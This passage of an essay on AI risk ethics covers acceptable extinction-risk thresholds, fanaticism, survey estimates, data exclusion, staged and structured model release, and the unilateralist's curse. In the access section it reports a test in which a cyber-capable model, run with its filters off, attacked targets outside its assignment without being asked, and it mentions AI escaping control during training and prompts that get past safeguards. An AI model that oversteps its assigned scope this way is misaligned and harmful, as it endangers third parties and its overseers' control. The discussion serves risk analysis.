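| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

With a gamma of 1, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none, because $g/\delta$ falls to 5, below the threshold of 6. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off, and nobody knows the actual risk.

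In a second model, everyone faces the whole risk on the day society adopts the AI. Jones finds the highest acceptable risk, $\delta^*$, from total welfare with and without it:

$$\delta^* = 1 - \frac{U_{\text{without AI}}}{U_{\text{with AI}}}$$

This is the same limit as $b/(1+b)$, where $b$ is the proportional gain in welfare. Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. Jones also considers AI that immediately makes consumption infinite, and AI that doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

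| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Even infinite wealth could justify a risk of only 7%, because well-being has a ceiling when gamma is above 1. With a gamma of 2, the average American is already at 6 on a scale that stops at 7, and ordinary growth would close part of that gap without AI. Longer lives can justify much more risk, because the model puts no such ceiling on them and because extra years of life are the same kind of thing as the years people would lose in a catastrophe.

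Jones then gives more weight to the future. If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls towards zero. If it also doubles life expectancy, the acceptable risk rises above 90%. Longer lives mean that more people are alive at any one time in every later century, so a planner who adds up everyone's welfare will accept a high risk to achieve that.

The 90% figure is a poor guide to whether to launch AI now, because it rests on the assumption that a society that refuses the gamble never gets the longer lives. If safer AI or ordinary medicine could provide them 20 years from now, later generations would lose very little by waiting. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can fall no further, and that his models leave this option out. Houlden (2024) added the option of pausing in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. He later found an error in his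 code, and in the corrected results a pause is the best choice in some cases where it originally was not.

### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom's earlier work did much to make extinction a central concern in ethics. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) examines the question only for people alive today, and compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation will still die of the disease. Similarly, about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically.

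Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they might have 1,400. Launching it at once would increase life expectancy if

$$(1-p) \times 1{,}400 > 40$$

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be one third, as in the break-even calculation with $b = 0.5$.

He then allows for waiting. Each year of delay costs people about a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, but gives researchers time to reduce the risk. The best delay depends on the risk today and on how much of the remaining risk they can remove each year:

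| Share of risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

These results depend heavily on how much people care about the distant future of their own lives. If they value each year 3% less than the one before, the best choice when facing a 50% risk that nobody can reduce changes from launching now to never launching. Old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old would lose less by waiting.

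Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a system is ready, when researchers can test the system itself. He therefore favours developing it quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

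The result would be very different for someone who cared only about humanity's survival. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Suppose the launch risk is 10% today, researchers can remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year. It is then worth waiting 22 years, until the launch risk falls to about 1%. With the same launch risk and rate of progress, launching now is best under Bostrom's formula for present people, because their own deaths make the loss from waiting 25 times as large. Binder likewise found that selfish people who value their own survival should gamble more than is good for humanity.

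The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, is appalled by Bostrom's paper. He objects that it leaves out future generations, and that ordinary people would think it mad to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He also points out that the paper contains nothing about consent. Requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The surgery analogy is weakest on this point because a surgeon gets the patient's consent before operating.

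In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic argued that earlier generations who counted only people alive at the time would have gambled everything on remote chances of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. Another reader defended the focus on present people, arguing that falling birth rates and ordinary politics suggest most of us care far more about living relatives than about distant descendants. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse counting only existing people, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible view.

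Average life expectancy can't be all that matters, even if we count only people alive today. Bostrom notes that $p$ can stand for the expected share of people who die instead of the chance that everyone does. Killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would also raise average life expectancy, from 40 years to 42, and almost everyone would call that monstrous. A gamble in which everybody faces the same odds is fairer, but something other than average life expectancy must make it fairer.

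### How physicists have set limits

Before the first atomic bomb test, scientists at Los Alamos worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could find no basis for this number. The physicists' report gave convincing reasons why a runaway reaction was impossible, but no probability. Hans Bethe, who had helped with the work, suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Compton apparently never corrected Buck's account, so he may have thought three in a million was about the right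 limit for a wartime weapon. With eight billion people alive, that risk amounts to 24,000 expected deaths.

Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, wrote mainly about a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State. Some people feared it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of exotic matter that would turn the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this couldn't happen. Two groups also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or converting many stars into such matter. One group calculated that the risk over the collider's ten-year life was below one in 50 million.

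Multiplying that probability by the six billion people then alive gives 120 expected deaths. Kent thought it clear that no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The other group's most cautious limit, one in 100,000, allowed for 60,000 expected deaths. In an earlier draft, that group described an even weaker limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". It removed such reassurances after Kent complained.

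These figures were upper limits on the risk, which may well have been zero. Kent argued that the limits weren't low enough to be reassuring on their own.

Kent derived a stricter standard from how British regulators treat nuclear waste. They try to keep the yearly risk of serious harm below one in a million for small groups of people who live near a disposal site. Kent scaled this from about five people to the whole world and got a limit of $10^{-15}$ a year, or one in a million billion. Including future generations lowered it to $10^{-22}$.

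Jones's limits are more than ten trillion times higher than $10^{-15}$, mostly because his AI would bring enormous benefits and the regulators' rule leaves benefits out. Kent concedes that a collider's discoveries might save many lives, and that a cost-benefit analysis could justify a looser limit than his. But a collider would need large benefits to justify even a one-in-50-million risk. If its discoveries were worth ten lives in a world of six billion, $b$ would be about $1.7 \times 10^{-9}$ and the break-even risk about one in 600 million.

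### The chance that the risk estimate is wrong

Fouchier's tiny estimate of the risk from his influenza research was only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is true of any such calculation, because the argument might rest on a false theory, a bad model or a slip in the arithmetic. If $X$ is the disaster and $A$ means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

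$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Experts usually report only $P(X \mid A)$. When that probability is extremely small, almost all of the risk comes from the second term of the sum.

Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below $10^{-40}$ that the collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Suppose there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the reasoning was flawed, and only a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it was. The overall risk would be $10^{-12}$, which is still very low but is $10^{28}$ times the quoted figure and a thousand times Kent's yearly limit of $10^{-15}$.

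Scientists may find this way of thinking unfamiliar. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* observes that in everyday research they often ignore an idea that has at best a 1% chance of being right. But for a possible global catastrophe, even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarmingly high. The paper suggests assigning someone to attack the case for safety.

Safety arguments about AI are much less certain than particle physics. Suppose a company's tests suggest that a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, but there is a 1% chance that the tests missed something important. If the risk in that case is 5%, the overall risk is about 0.05%, which is enough to reach the limit for someone who values the future at $1{,}000V$ and expects it to gain nothing.

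Arguments that AI will almost certainly kill everyone can be wrong too. Someone who is 99% sure of disaster if a certain argument is sound, but gives the argument only an even chance of being sound, should have a much lower overall estimate unless she has other reasons to expect disaster. Allowing for mistakes moves extreme estimates in both directions towards the middle. It's unclear how far they should move, because nobody has a good way to estimate the risk if the main argument fails.

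### Expected value and fanaticism

The break-even calculation relies on expected value, which can give absurd results when the stakes are huge and the probabilities tiny. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to create $10^{30}$ happy lives in return. You think there is a one in $10^{20}$ chance that he is telling the truth. Handing it over then creates ten billion happy lives in expectation, so by expected value you should do it. Fanaticism is the view that you should, because a tiny chance of a large enough value is always better than a guaranteed smaller one.

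Most people think fanaticism, the view that even a tiny chance of a big enough prize is better than a certain benefit, is crazy, but it is hard to avoid. Suppose you would always accept a 1% cut in your chance of success if the prize became big enough. It seems reasonable to swap a certain benefit for a 99% chance of one a thousand times larger, and then to make the same sort of trade again. After about 2,300 trades, your chance of getting anything is one in ten billion. To stop, you have to refuse some trade in which the chance falls by only 1% and the prize grows as much as you like. "In Defense of Fanaticism" (Hayden Wilkinson, 2022) argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences than accepting it.

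*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers whether worrying about AI is another case of Pascal's mugging. Its principle is that the bigger a possible disaster is, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. A critic might say that this would forbid almost anything. The reply is that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. They are rough, but someone still had to decide whether to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* when the engineers who warned against it also had only rough estimates.

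That reply works for AI as a whole, but not for every decision within it. A researcher might think that publishing her paper would raise the chance of extinction by one in ten billion. That is less than one expected death if she counts only the people alive today, but a million if she counts the $10^{16}$ future lives in Bostrom's older calculation. Whether she should publish may then depend entirely on whether she should give such tiny probabilities their full weight.

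A ceiling on value, like the one in Jones's model, avoids fanaticism because beyond some point a larger benefit adds almost no value. But a ceiling on the value of humanity's whole future would weaken the case for protecting that future from small risks.

### Rules that could replace expected value

In his 2013 paper on existential risk, Bostrom proposed maxipok, a rule of thumb that we should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Someone who follows it can ignore the mugger, since $10^{30}$ extra lives don't raise that probability.

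Maxipok is also a sensible way to weigh the risks of not developing AI, because it counts extinction from any cause. If AI adds a 2% risk but would prevent a 3% risk from pandemics and other threats, building it is better than never building it. If waiting ten years would cut the AI risk to 1% and expose humanity to a 0.3% risk from other causes, waiting is better.

But a strict follower of maxipok would also wait ten years to reduce the chance of extinction by one in a billion. At the current rate, about 620 million people would die during those ten years, some of them from diseases that AI might have cured. Bostrom meant maxipok as a guide, not an absolute principle, so he can make an exception here. He would then need some way to decide how much risk is worth taking to prevent a given number of deaths, and maxipok doesn't provide one.

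Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate change, proposed a narrower rule in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006). People should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only when

- they have no reliable probabilities;
- they care little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could have outcomes they can't accept;
- the outcomes they are considering are realistic.

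The last condition rules out the mugger. But deciding whether an outcome is realistic means judging roughly how probable it is, and this rule is for situations where nobody can do that reliably.

The condition about gains is the hardest for AI to meet. It holds for a rich person whom AI would only make richer, since in Jones's model she is already close to the ceiling, but a woman with incurable cancer may have a great deal to gain. Not developing AI may also have an unacceptable worst outcome, such as an engineered pandemic that kills everyone when AI could have stopped it. If the worst outcome is extinction either way, we can't use Gardiner's rule to choose between the options. The rule is more useful for smaller decisions. A company that could launch a month earlier by skipping a safety test would gain little that it couldn't have a month later, so it should run the test.

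Fixed thresholds are the simplest alternative. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that outside assessors could limit each leading AI company to some level of existential risk, such as 1% a month. That isn't very strict, because a company that stayed at the limit for a year would have about an 11% chance of causing an existential catastrophe.

Gan (2026) models a similar limit in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, using the forecasters' guesses. The catastrophe in this model is an irreversible loss of human control, which might not kill everyone. Without more safety research, the most advanced system would be about 57 times over the limit. If a company put all its computing power into safety research, it could halve the danger every 2.9 months, so it would need about 17 months to meet the limit. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, but it would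 have to be at least 57% as productive as the forecasters assume for the company to meet the limit within a delay of one year, after which a rival could catch up.

In the model, a company could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8% by doing its safety research first and then developing at the usual speed. Its customers would get 13% less value from its services over five years. That is a small loss for such a large reduction in risk, but 8% is still more than Jones would accept for 10% growth alone if gamma is 2 or more.

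Someone who ignores every risk below a threshold avoids fanaticism, but many ignored risks can add up to a serious one. A limit on AI risk alone also ignores the dangers AI might reduce. For example, a 1% limit would forbid a system with a 2% risk of causing extinction, even if it removed a 5% risk of extinction from something else. A limit on the net change in risk would avoid this mistake, though it would be harder to apply.

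The best argument for thresholds is that people can set them in advance. Kent wanted the public, advised by experts with no stake in the outcome, to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed a risky experiment. A company with a finished system and impatient investors will probably find its own estimate of the risk acceptable, whatever that estimate is.

### What surveys of AI researchers can tell us

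*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an early survey, found that experts gave about a one-in-three chance that developing superintelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. This isn't an estimate of extinction risk, because an outcome can be bad without killing anyone.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger survey, run in 2023, that asked about extinction more directly. One group of AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group, asked about the same outcome happening because people failed to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The more specific event can't be more likely than the general one, so the wording alone seems to have doubled the answer.

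Forecasters with good track records, known as superforecasters, have given lower estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, even after months of discussion. AI has advanced so much since 2022 and 2023 that people might answer quite differently now, and nobody can check the superforecasters' accuracy on this question.

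These estimates are also for AI as a whole, and they account for the precautions people expect developers to take. A developer needs to know how much her own system would add to the risk and how much the risk would fall if she waited, but she can't work out either from a survey answer of 5%.

More precise estimates of extinction risk wouldn't change many people's conclusions, because the risk they can accept is far above or far below all the median estimates. Someone who counts only present people, expects AI to make their lives 50% better and has no chance to wait can accept a risk of up to 33%. Someone who values the future at $1{,}000V$ and expects it to gain nothing from AI can accept only 0.05%. The difference between 0.38% and 5% matters most to people whose limits fall in between, such as those who accept Jones's figures of 1.9% to 4.9% for faster growth without longer lives.

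## Drawing the line at the project, the data, the release or the use

A developer who thinks a capability is too risky as it stands can abandon the project, or she can draw the line at the training data, the release, access or permitted use. Drawing the line later keeps more of the benefits, but she has to trust more people to respect it.

### Choosing the project

In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the principle that people should try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, above all those that protect against the dangers. The principle is useful even if every technology will be invented eventually, because the order still matters. Suppose a new kind of attack will arrive in 2030 and the defence against it in 2032. Bringing the defence forward by a year or delaying the attack by a year would halve the time people are exposed, and doing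 both would eliminate it.

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika applied similar thinking to AI in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They wanted safety researchers to ask whether a project improves safety more than it improves general capability. More capable systems are often safer in some respects, if only because they make fewer mistakes, so a researcher can present almost any progress as safety work. For example, a method that helps an image classifier notice pictures unlike anything in its training data would count as safety work if it left the classifier's ordinary accuracy unchanged, but a larger model that noticed more of these pictures only because it was better at everything would not count.

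The obvious objection is that safety and capability are hard to separate. Researchers developed methods of training language models on human ratings partly to make the models do what people intend, but these methods also made chatbots far more useful, which helped start a commercial race. Richard Ren and colleagues found in *Safetywashing* (2024) that scores on many safety tests closely follow general capability. Safety researchers may also need capable models to study, in which case some capability work helps them.

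The test can still sort the easy cases, which may be all a researcher choosing between two projects needs. It doesn't settle hard cases such as training on human ratings, where someone would have to estimate how much sooner dangerous systems arrived because of it and how much better people could control them. It also isn't designed to address ordinary misuse. A filter that detects requests for help with weapons adds little general capability, but a government could retrain it to detect plans for a protest.

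Refusing a project gives up all its benefits, and in a crowded field it may prevent little harm because someone else will do the work.

### Leaving things out of the training data

Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA much as a language model is trained on text. It can predict the effects of mutations and generate new sequences. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, its training data contained more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and included over 128,000 whole genomes. The developers deliberately left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants. They kept viruses that infect bacteria, which could be useful against infections.

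ScienceBlog reports that the model does poorly on the excluded viruses, and on some tasks no better than chance. This also makes it less useful to people who study human viruses for good reasons. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that the exclusion weakened predictions about these viruses, and a researcher needs such predictions to judge whether a new mutation is dangerous.

Evo 2 is fully open, as Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year* points out, so the developers can't control what anyone does with their own copy. Later tests in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) suggest the exclusion is a limited safeguard, because further training can restore some of the missing ability. The exclusion still stops people who lack the skill to do that and makes accidental harm less likely, but it isn't enough to stop a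 capable, determined group.

Excluding data works best when the harmful use needs material that the good uses don't. That was partly true of Evo 2, but not of a car's pedestrian tracker, which has to learn from pictures of pedestrians.

A developer can at least avoid using pictures of real people. Maximov, Meinhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven but Privacy-Conscious*, replaced everyone in MOT17, a collection of street and shopping-mall videos, with artificial people in the same poses. Blurring the figures would have made models trained on the videos perform worse on normal footage, and replacing only the faces would have left people recognisable by their clothes and walk. The researchers never trained their software on real identities, and trackers trained on the altered videos performed competitively.

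This protects the people who walked past the camera during filming, but not people whom somebody later follows with the finished tracker. Maximov and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they note that pedestrian datasets help to develop controversial surveillance, but they think the research is worth doing because driverless cars need it.

### The Duke dataset

In March 2014, researchers at Duke University filmed their campus with eight cameras. They recorded 85 minutes on each, at a time when they knew students would be walking between classes, and captured about 2,000 people in more than two million frames. In 2016, with colleagues in Italy, they published the footage as DukeMTMC, a dataset for testing systems that track many people across multiple cameras. The US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation funded the work.

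Duke's ethics board had approved filming in a defined indoor space, with the data available only on request, according to The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019). The researchers instead filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website.

Carlo Tomasi, the professor responsible, took the blame in *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), a letter to the student newspaper, The Duke Chronicle. He wrote that his team had put posters at every entrance to the area, with contact details for anyone who wanted their data erased, and that nobody had asked. This was a very weak form of consent, because a student hurrying to class would have had to stop, read the poster, and guess who might be using her picture four years later.

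Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace, who investigated public collections of faces, verified 143 papers by researchers in China that used the data and 57 by researchers in the United States. *Duke MTMC Dataset* (Harvey, 2021) lists papers linked to two Chinese military institutions and to Hikvision, Megvii, SenseTime and CloudWalk, four companies that supplied Chinese police with face recognition. It also lists the US Department of Homeland Security and Vision Semantics, the British company whose technology Veritone later bought and turned into Track. The papers show only that researchers tested methods on the footage, not that any police force used the results.

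Tomasi wrote that he had never worked on face recognition and had no interest in who the people were. That may well be true, but it was easy to foresee that others would be interested in surveillance. The dataset's creators had themselves named security and surveillance among the applications their performance measures suited.

Following the approved plan would probably have helped, because vetting requests would have let the team turn away a military academy. The board could do less about surveillance, because under US rules, ethics boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. Its job was to protect the students in the footage, and nobody was responsible for protecting people whom the resulting software might track.

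Duke took the website down on 25 April 2019, after press reports had prompted the board to investigate. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined a one-in-five sample of papers citing the dataset or others derived from it. It found 73 uses in papers published in 2020, which suggests about 365 that year. One use was of the original dataset and 72 were of derived datasets, including 63 of DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of cropped pictures for person re-identification that had stayed online. Some of these papers must have been under way before the withdrawal, so the figures don't mean that hundreds of researchers knowingly ignored it.

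Many may not have known about the withdrawal, because the website simply disappeared and Tomasi's explanation was in a student newspaper. Nor did the withdrawal come with a request to stop using the data. The creators of Tiny Images, another withdrawn dataset, did ask people to stop using it and delete their copies. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reported that there was still no standard process for withdrawing a dataset.

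Researchers were still using the Duke pictures in 2026, when most of the undergraduates in them were in their thirties. *Intra-Class Diversity Loss for Person Re-Identification* (2026) lists the pictures among three "widely used" datasets, and *From Calibration to Refinement* (2026) reports results on them while noting that the set is not public. Some researchers use other data instead. *ANFI* (2026), for example, tests its method on five other datasets.

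### Releasing a little at a time

Withholding works much better before anyone outside the developer has a copy. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer scientists from Brown University had already published their own replica.

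GPT-2 was very weak by today's standards, and the full model did little visible harm, so its staged release is little evidence of how the approach would work for something dangerous. Staging the release did give OpenAI nine months in which it could still change its mind. A delay like this is most useful when people can prepare for the release. They can sometimes do that by fixing software flaws, but they mostly can't prepare for better face recognition.

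Keeping research private also has drawbacks, even for safety. Outsiders can't check claims about a secret dataset or look for bias in a secret model. For data about people, a reasonable compromise is to review access requests one at a time, as *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) recommends. Of the 14 prominent datasets it examines, 11 had already been taken down, which suggests that many creators thought about access too late.

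### Choosing who gets access

Structured access means letting people use a system under conditions its developer controls, without giving them the system itself. Usually the system runs on the developer's servers and users send it requests, so the developer can tighten the conditions later.

Two companies used this approach for powerful models in 2026. Anthropic offered the same model as Claude Fable 5, with stricter safeguards, and as Claude Mythos 5, with looser ones. In its June system card for both, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In September, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported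 that only a small group of testers would have the full capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen that access through its Daybreak programme.

A limited release can give defenders a head start. If a model is very good at finding flaws in software, the people who maintain the software can use it first and fix what it finds. This approach also preserves more of the benefit than withholding the model from everyone.

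A company that gives only defenders the unrestricted version of a model has to decide who counts as a defender, and it will make mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people apply and ten of them mean harm. If the company's checks catch nine of the ten and wrongly reject 5% of the honest applicants, about 50 honest people are turned away and one dangerous person still gets access. That may be a good result if the danger is credit-card fraud, but it is a terrible one if a single person with the model could start a pandemic.

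Some honest people will be more likely to be turned away than others. A bank with a security department can easily prove that it has systems to defend. That will be harder for a volunteer who maintains a piece of free software, or for a small hospital in a country where the company has no office. Both may be easier targets than the bank, and attackers will look for those whose systems were repaired last.

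Favouritism is also a risk when the company chooses among applicants, because it wants paying customers and may prefer people who are unlikely to criticise it. An outside body could reduce favouritism by writing the criteria and hearing appeals, though the company would still know far more than anyone else about what the model can do.

Access limits fail if an approved user shares an account, someone uses prompts to get past the public version's safeguards, or someone steals the model. They also don't address attacks that a model carries out without being asked, which can happen even when the user is trustworthy. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment, according to The Next Web (2026).

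### Forbidding particular uses

A rule about permitted use preserves the most benefit, because people can still do everything it doesn't forbid. It may also prevent the least harm, since it works only if users obey it or the developer can catch those who don't.

The Duke dataset had such a rule in its licence, which banned commercial use, but a police force or an army isn't a commercial user. Lic terms also tend to get lost as people build on one another's work. Peng and colleagues looked at 21 online collections of code that offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's withdrawn set of about ten million pictures of faces. Microsoft had restricted the pictures to non-commercial research, but only three of the 21 passed the restriction on. It was also unclear whether the licence covered models. In one online discussion they found, a commenter said nearly everyone assumes such licences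 don't apply to trained models, because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did.

A company that runs the model itself can enforce its rules better, unless the customer is more powerful than the company. In early 2026 the US defence department wanted to be free to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance inside the United States and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. The department replied that it had no plans for either but wouldn't let a supplier decide how it could lawfully use what it bought.

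Anthropic's reasons for the two exceptions were quite different. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI can assemble scattered and individually harmless records into a picture of anyone's whole life, and that the law hasn't caught up with this. That objection applies even when the tool works as intended, and a more accurate model would strengthen it. His main point about autonomous weapons was that today's models aren't reliable enough, which becomes less of an objection as accuracy improves. A developer should know which kind of objection she is making, because a customer who resolves her concerns about reliability will expect her to drop the restriction.

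On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic sued. In late March a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation made under a different law. The rulings, neither of them final, left Anthropic shut out of defence contracts but let other agencies keep using Claude.

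The department has a serious argument that a military that had to ask its suppliers' permission would answer to them instead of to the public, who can vote out a government but not Amodei. The reply is that refusing to sell something is not governing, and few people think a chemist must supply an army with whatever the law allows. That reply is weaker if a handful of companies make all the best models and adopt the same terms, because their contracts would then work much like laws.

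The two exceptions might not have worked well even if the department had accepted them, because a supplier may see very little of what its customer does on a classified network. Officials who objected to an order could still have cited a written limit. By holding out, Anthropic also made the question of domestic surveillance public, which a quiet compromise wouldn't have done.

### Which mistakes a developer can undo

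Wherever a developer draws the line, she may later find that she drew it in the wrong place.

| Where the line is | If she was too strict | If she was too lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Project | She can start later | Other people may have learned how to do it |
| Data | She can train again with what was missing | She can train a safer model, but copies of the old one remain |
| Release | She can publish later | She can't get the copies back |
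| Access | She can admit more people | She can remove users, but not undo what they did |
| Use | She can permit more | She can forbid a use from now on, if she can detect it |

A developer can later relax limits that prove too strict, which favours starting strict, but can't undo the harm caused by the delay. If a model that would have found a cure is published five years late, some patients will have died waiting for it. The table leaves out these deaths because it describes only what the developer can undo.

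For ordinary harms, limits on access and use are often good enough. If police use a hosted search tool to follow the mayor's critics, a journalist may find out, the company can cut off their access, and a court can award compensation to the people they followed. These remedies take time and need someone to notice the harm, but this kind of harm allows for both. Refusing the whole project to prevent a few wrongful stops would mean giving up a great deal for a small gain in safety.

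If one misuse could kill everyone, even the first must be prevented, so the line probably has to be drawn before use, at the project, the data or the release. If the danger is that the system itself will escape human control, even withholding it from the public may be too late, because its developer could lose control of it during training or internal use. The remaining option in that case is not to build the system, or to halt its training.

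Limits on access and use are weakest when the risk is a permanent dictatorship, because the dangerous user would be a government. A government could pass any vetting it wrote the rules for, and it could punish a supplier that enforced a ban.

Developers can draw several lines at once, but they may provide less protection than they seem to. Suppose data exclusion and access control each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures were independent, both would fail only 1% of the time. But someone who stole the model would escape the access controls and could also train it on the excluded data. If there is also a 5% chance of such a theft, the chance that both fail is about 6%. Adding a written ban on misuse would hardly change that, since a thief would ignore it.

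The laboratory with a method of matching people by their clothes could combine several of these lines. It could run the searches for missing people itself, train the system on artificial pedestrians, and delete each result when the search ends. It would have to pay for the servers for as long as anyone needed the searches. That expense is a burden for a university team, and it is one reason researchers post their work on a public website instead.

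## Deciding alone and deciding together

A developer who keeps her software private protects people only until someone else releases the same thing. If several groups can release it, the group most optimistic about the consequences effectively makes the decision.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five groups have each discovered something that should stay unpublished. All five want what is best for everyone, but each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do more good than harm. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

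$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

Suppose each group has a 10% chance of wrongly going ahead with a harmful project, and the groups decide independently. With ten groups, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%, although no group is more careless than if it were the only one. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, compare this to an auction in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. The curse arises even if no one is selfish and people underestimate a project's value as often as they overestimate it. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many other people could have done this and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

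The calculation assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. If they read the same papers and share blind spots, ten groups may be hardly more dangerous than one. The curse is also weaker for obviously terrible projects, because few people misjudge those. Extinction risk from AI isn't obvious, since well-informed people's estimates differ by a factor of ten or more.

The unilateralist's curse gives a developer reason to doubt her belief that someone else will build a capability anyway. If four other laboratories could have published a method for matching people by their clothes and none has, they may have noticed a danger that she has missed.

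### The principle of conformity and the case for dissent

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. People who can each act alone, and who are trying to serve the common good, should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They suggest three ways to do this:

- **Talk first.** The groups share their evidence and reasoning. This may not produce agreement, and it isn't possible if the evidence is itself the dangerous thing.
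- **Adjust for being the optimist.** Each group asks what the project would be worth if every other group had judged it harmful. In one version of their model, a person who is the only one able to act should go ahead if she expects any benefit at all. One of four such people should go ahead only if the benefit she expects is at least as large as the typical error in her estimate.
- **Defer to the group.** Each group keeps its own opinion but follows the law, a majority vote, or the result it thinks a vote would have.

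Voting works very well in the example of the five groups. A majority would publish only if at least three of them made the same mistake, and the chance of that is less than 1%.

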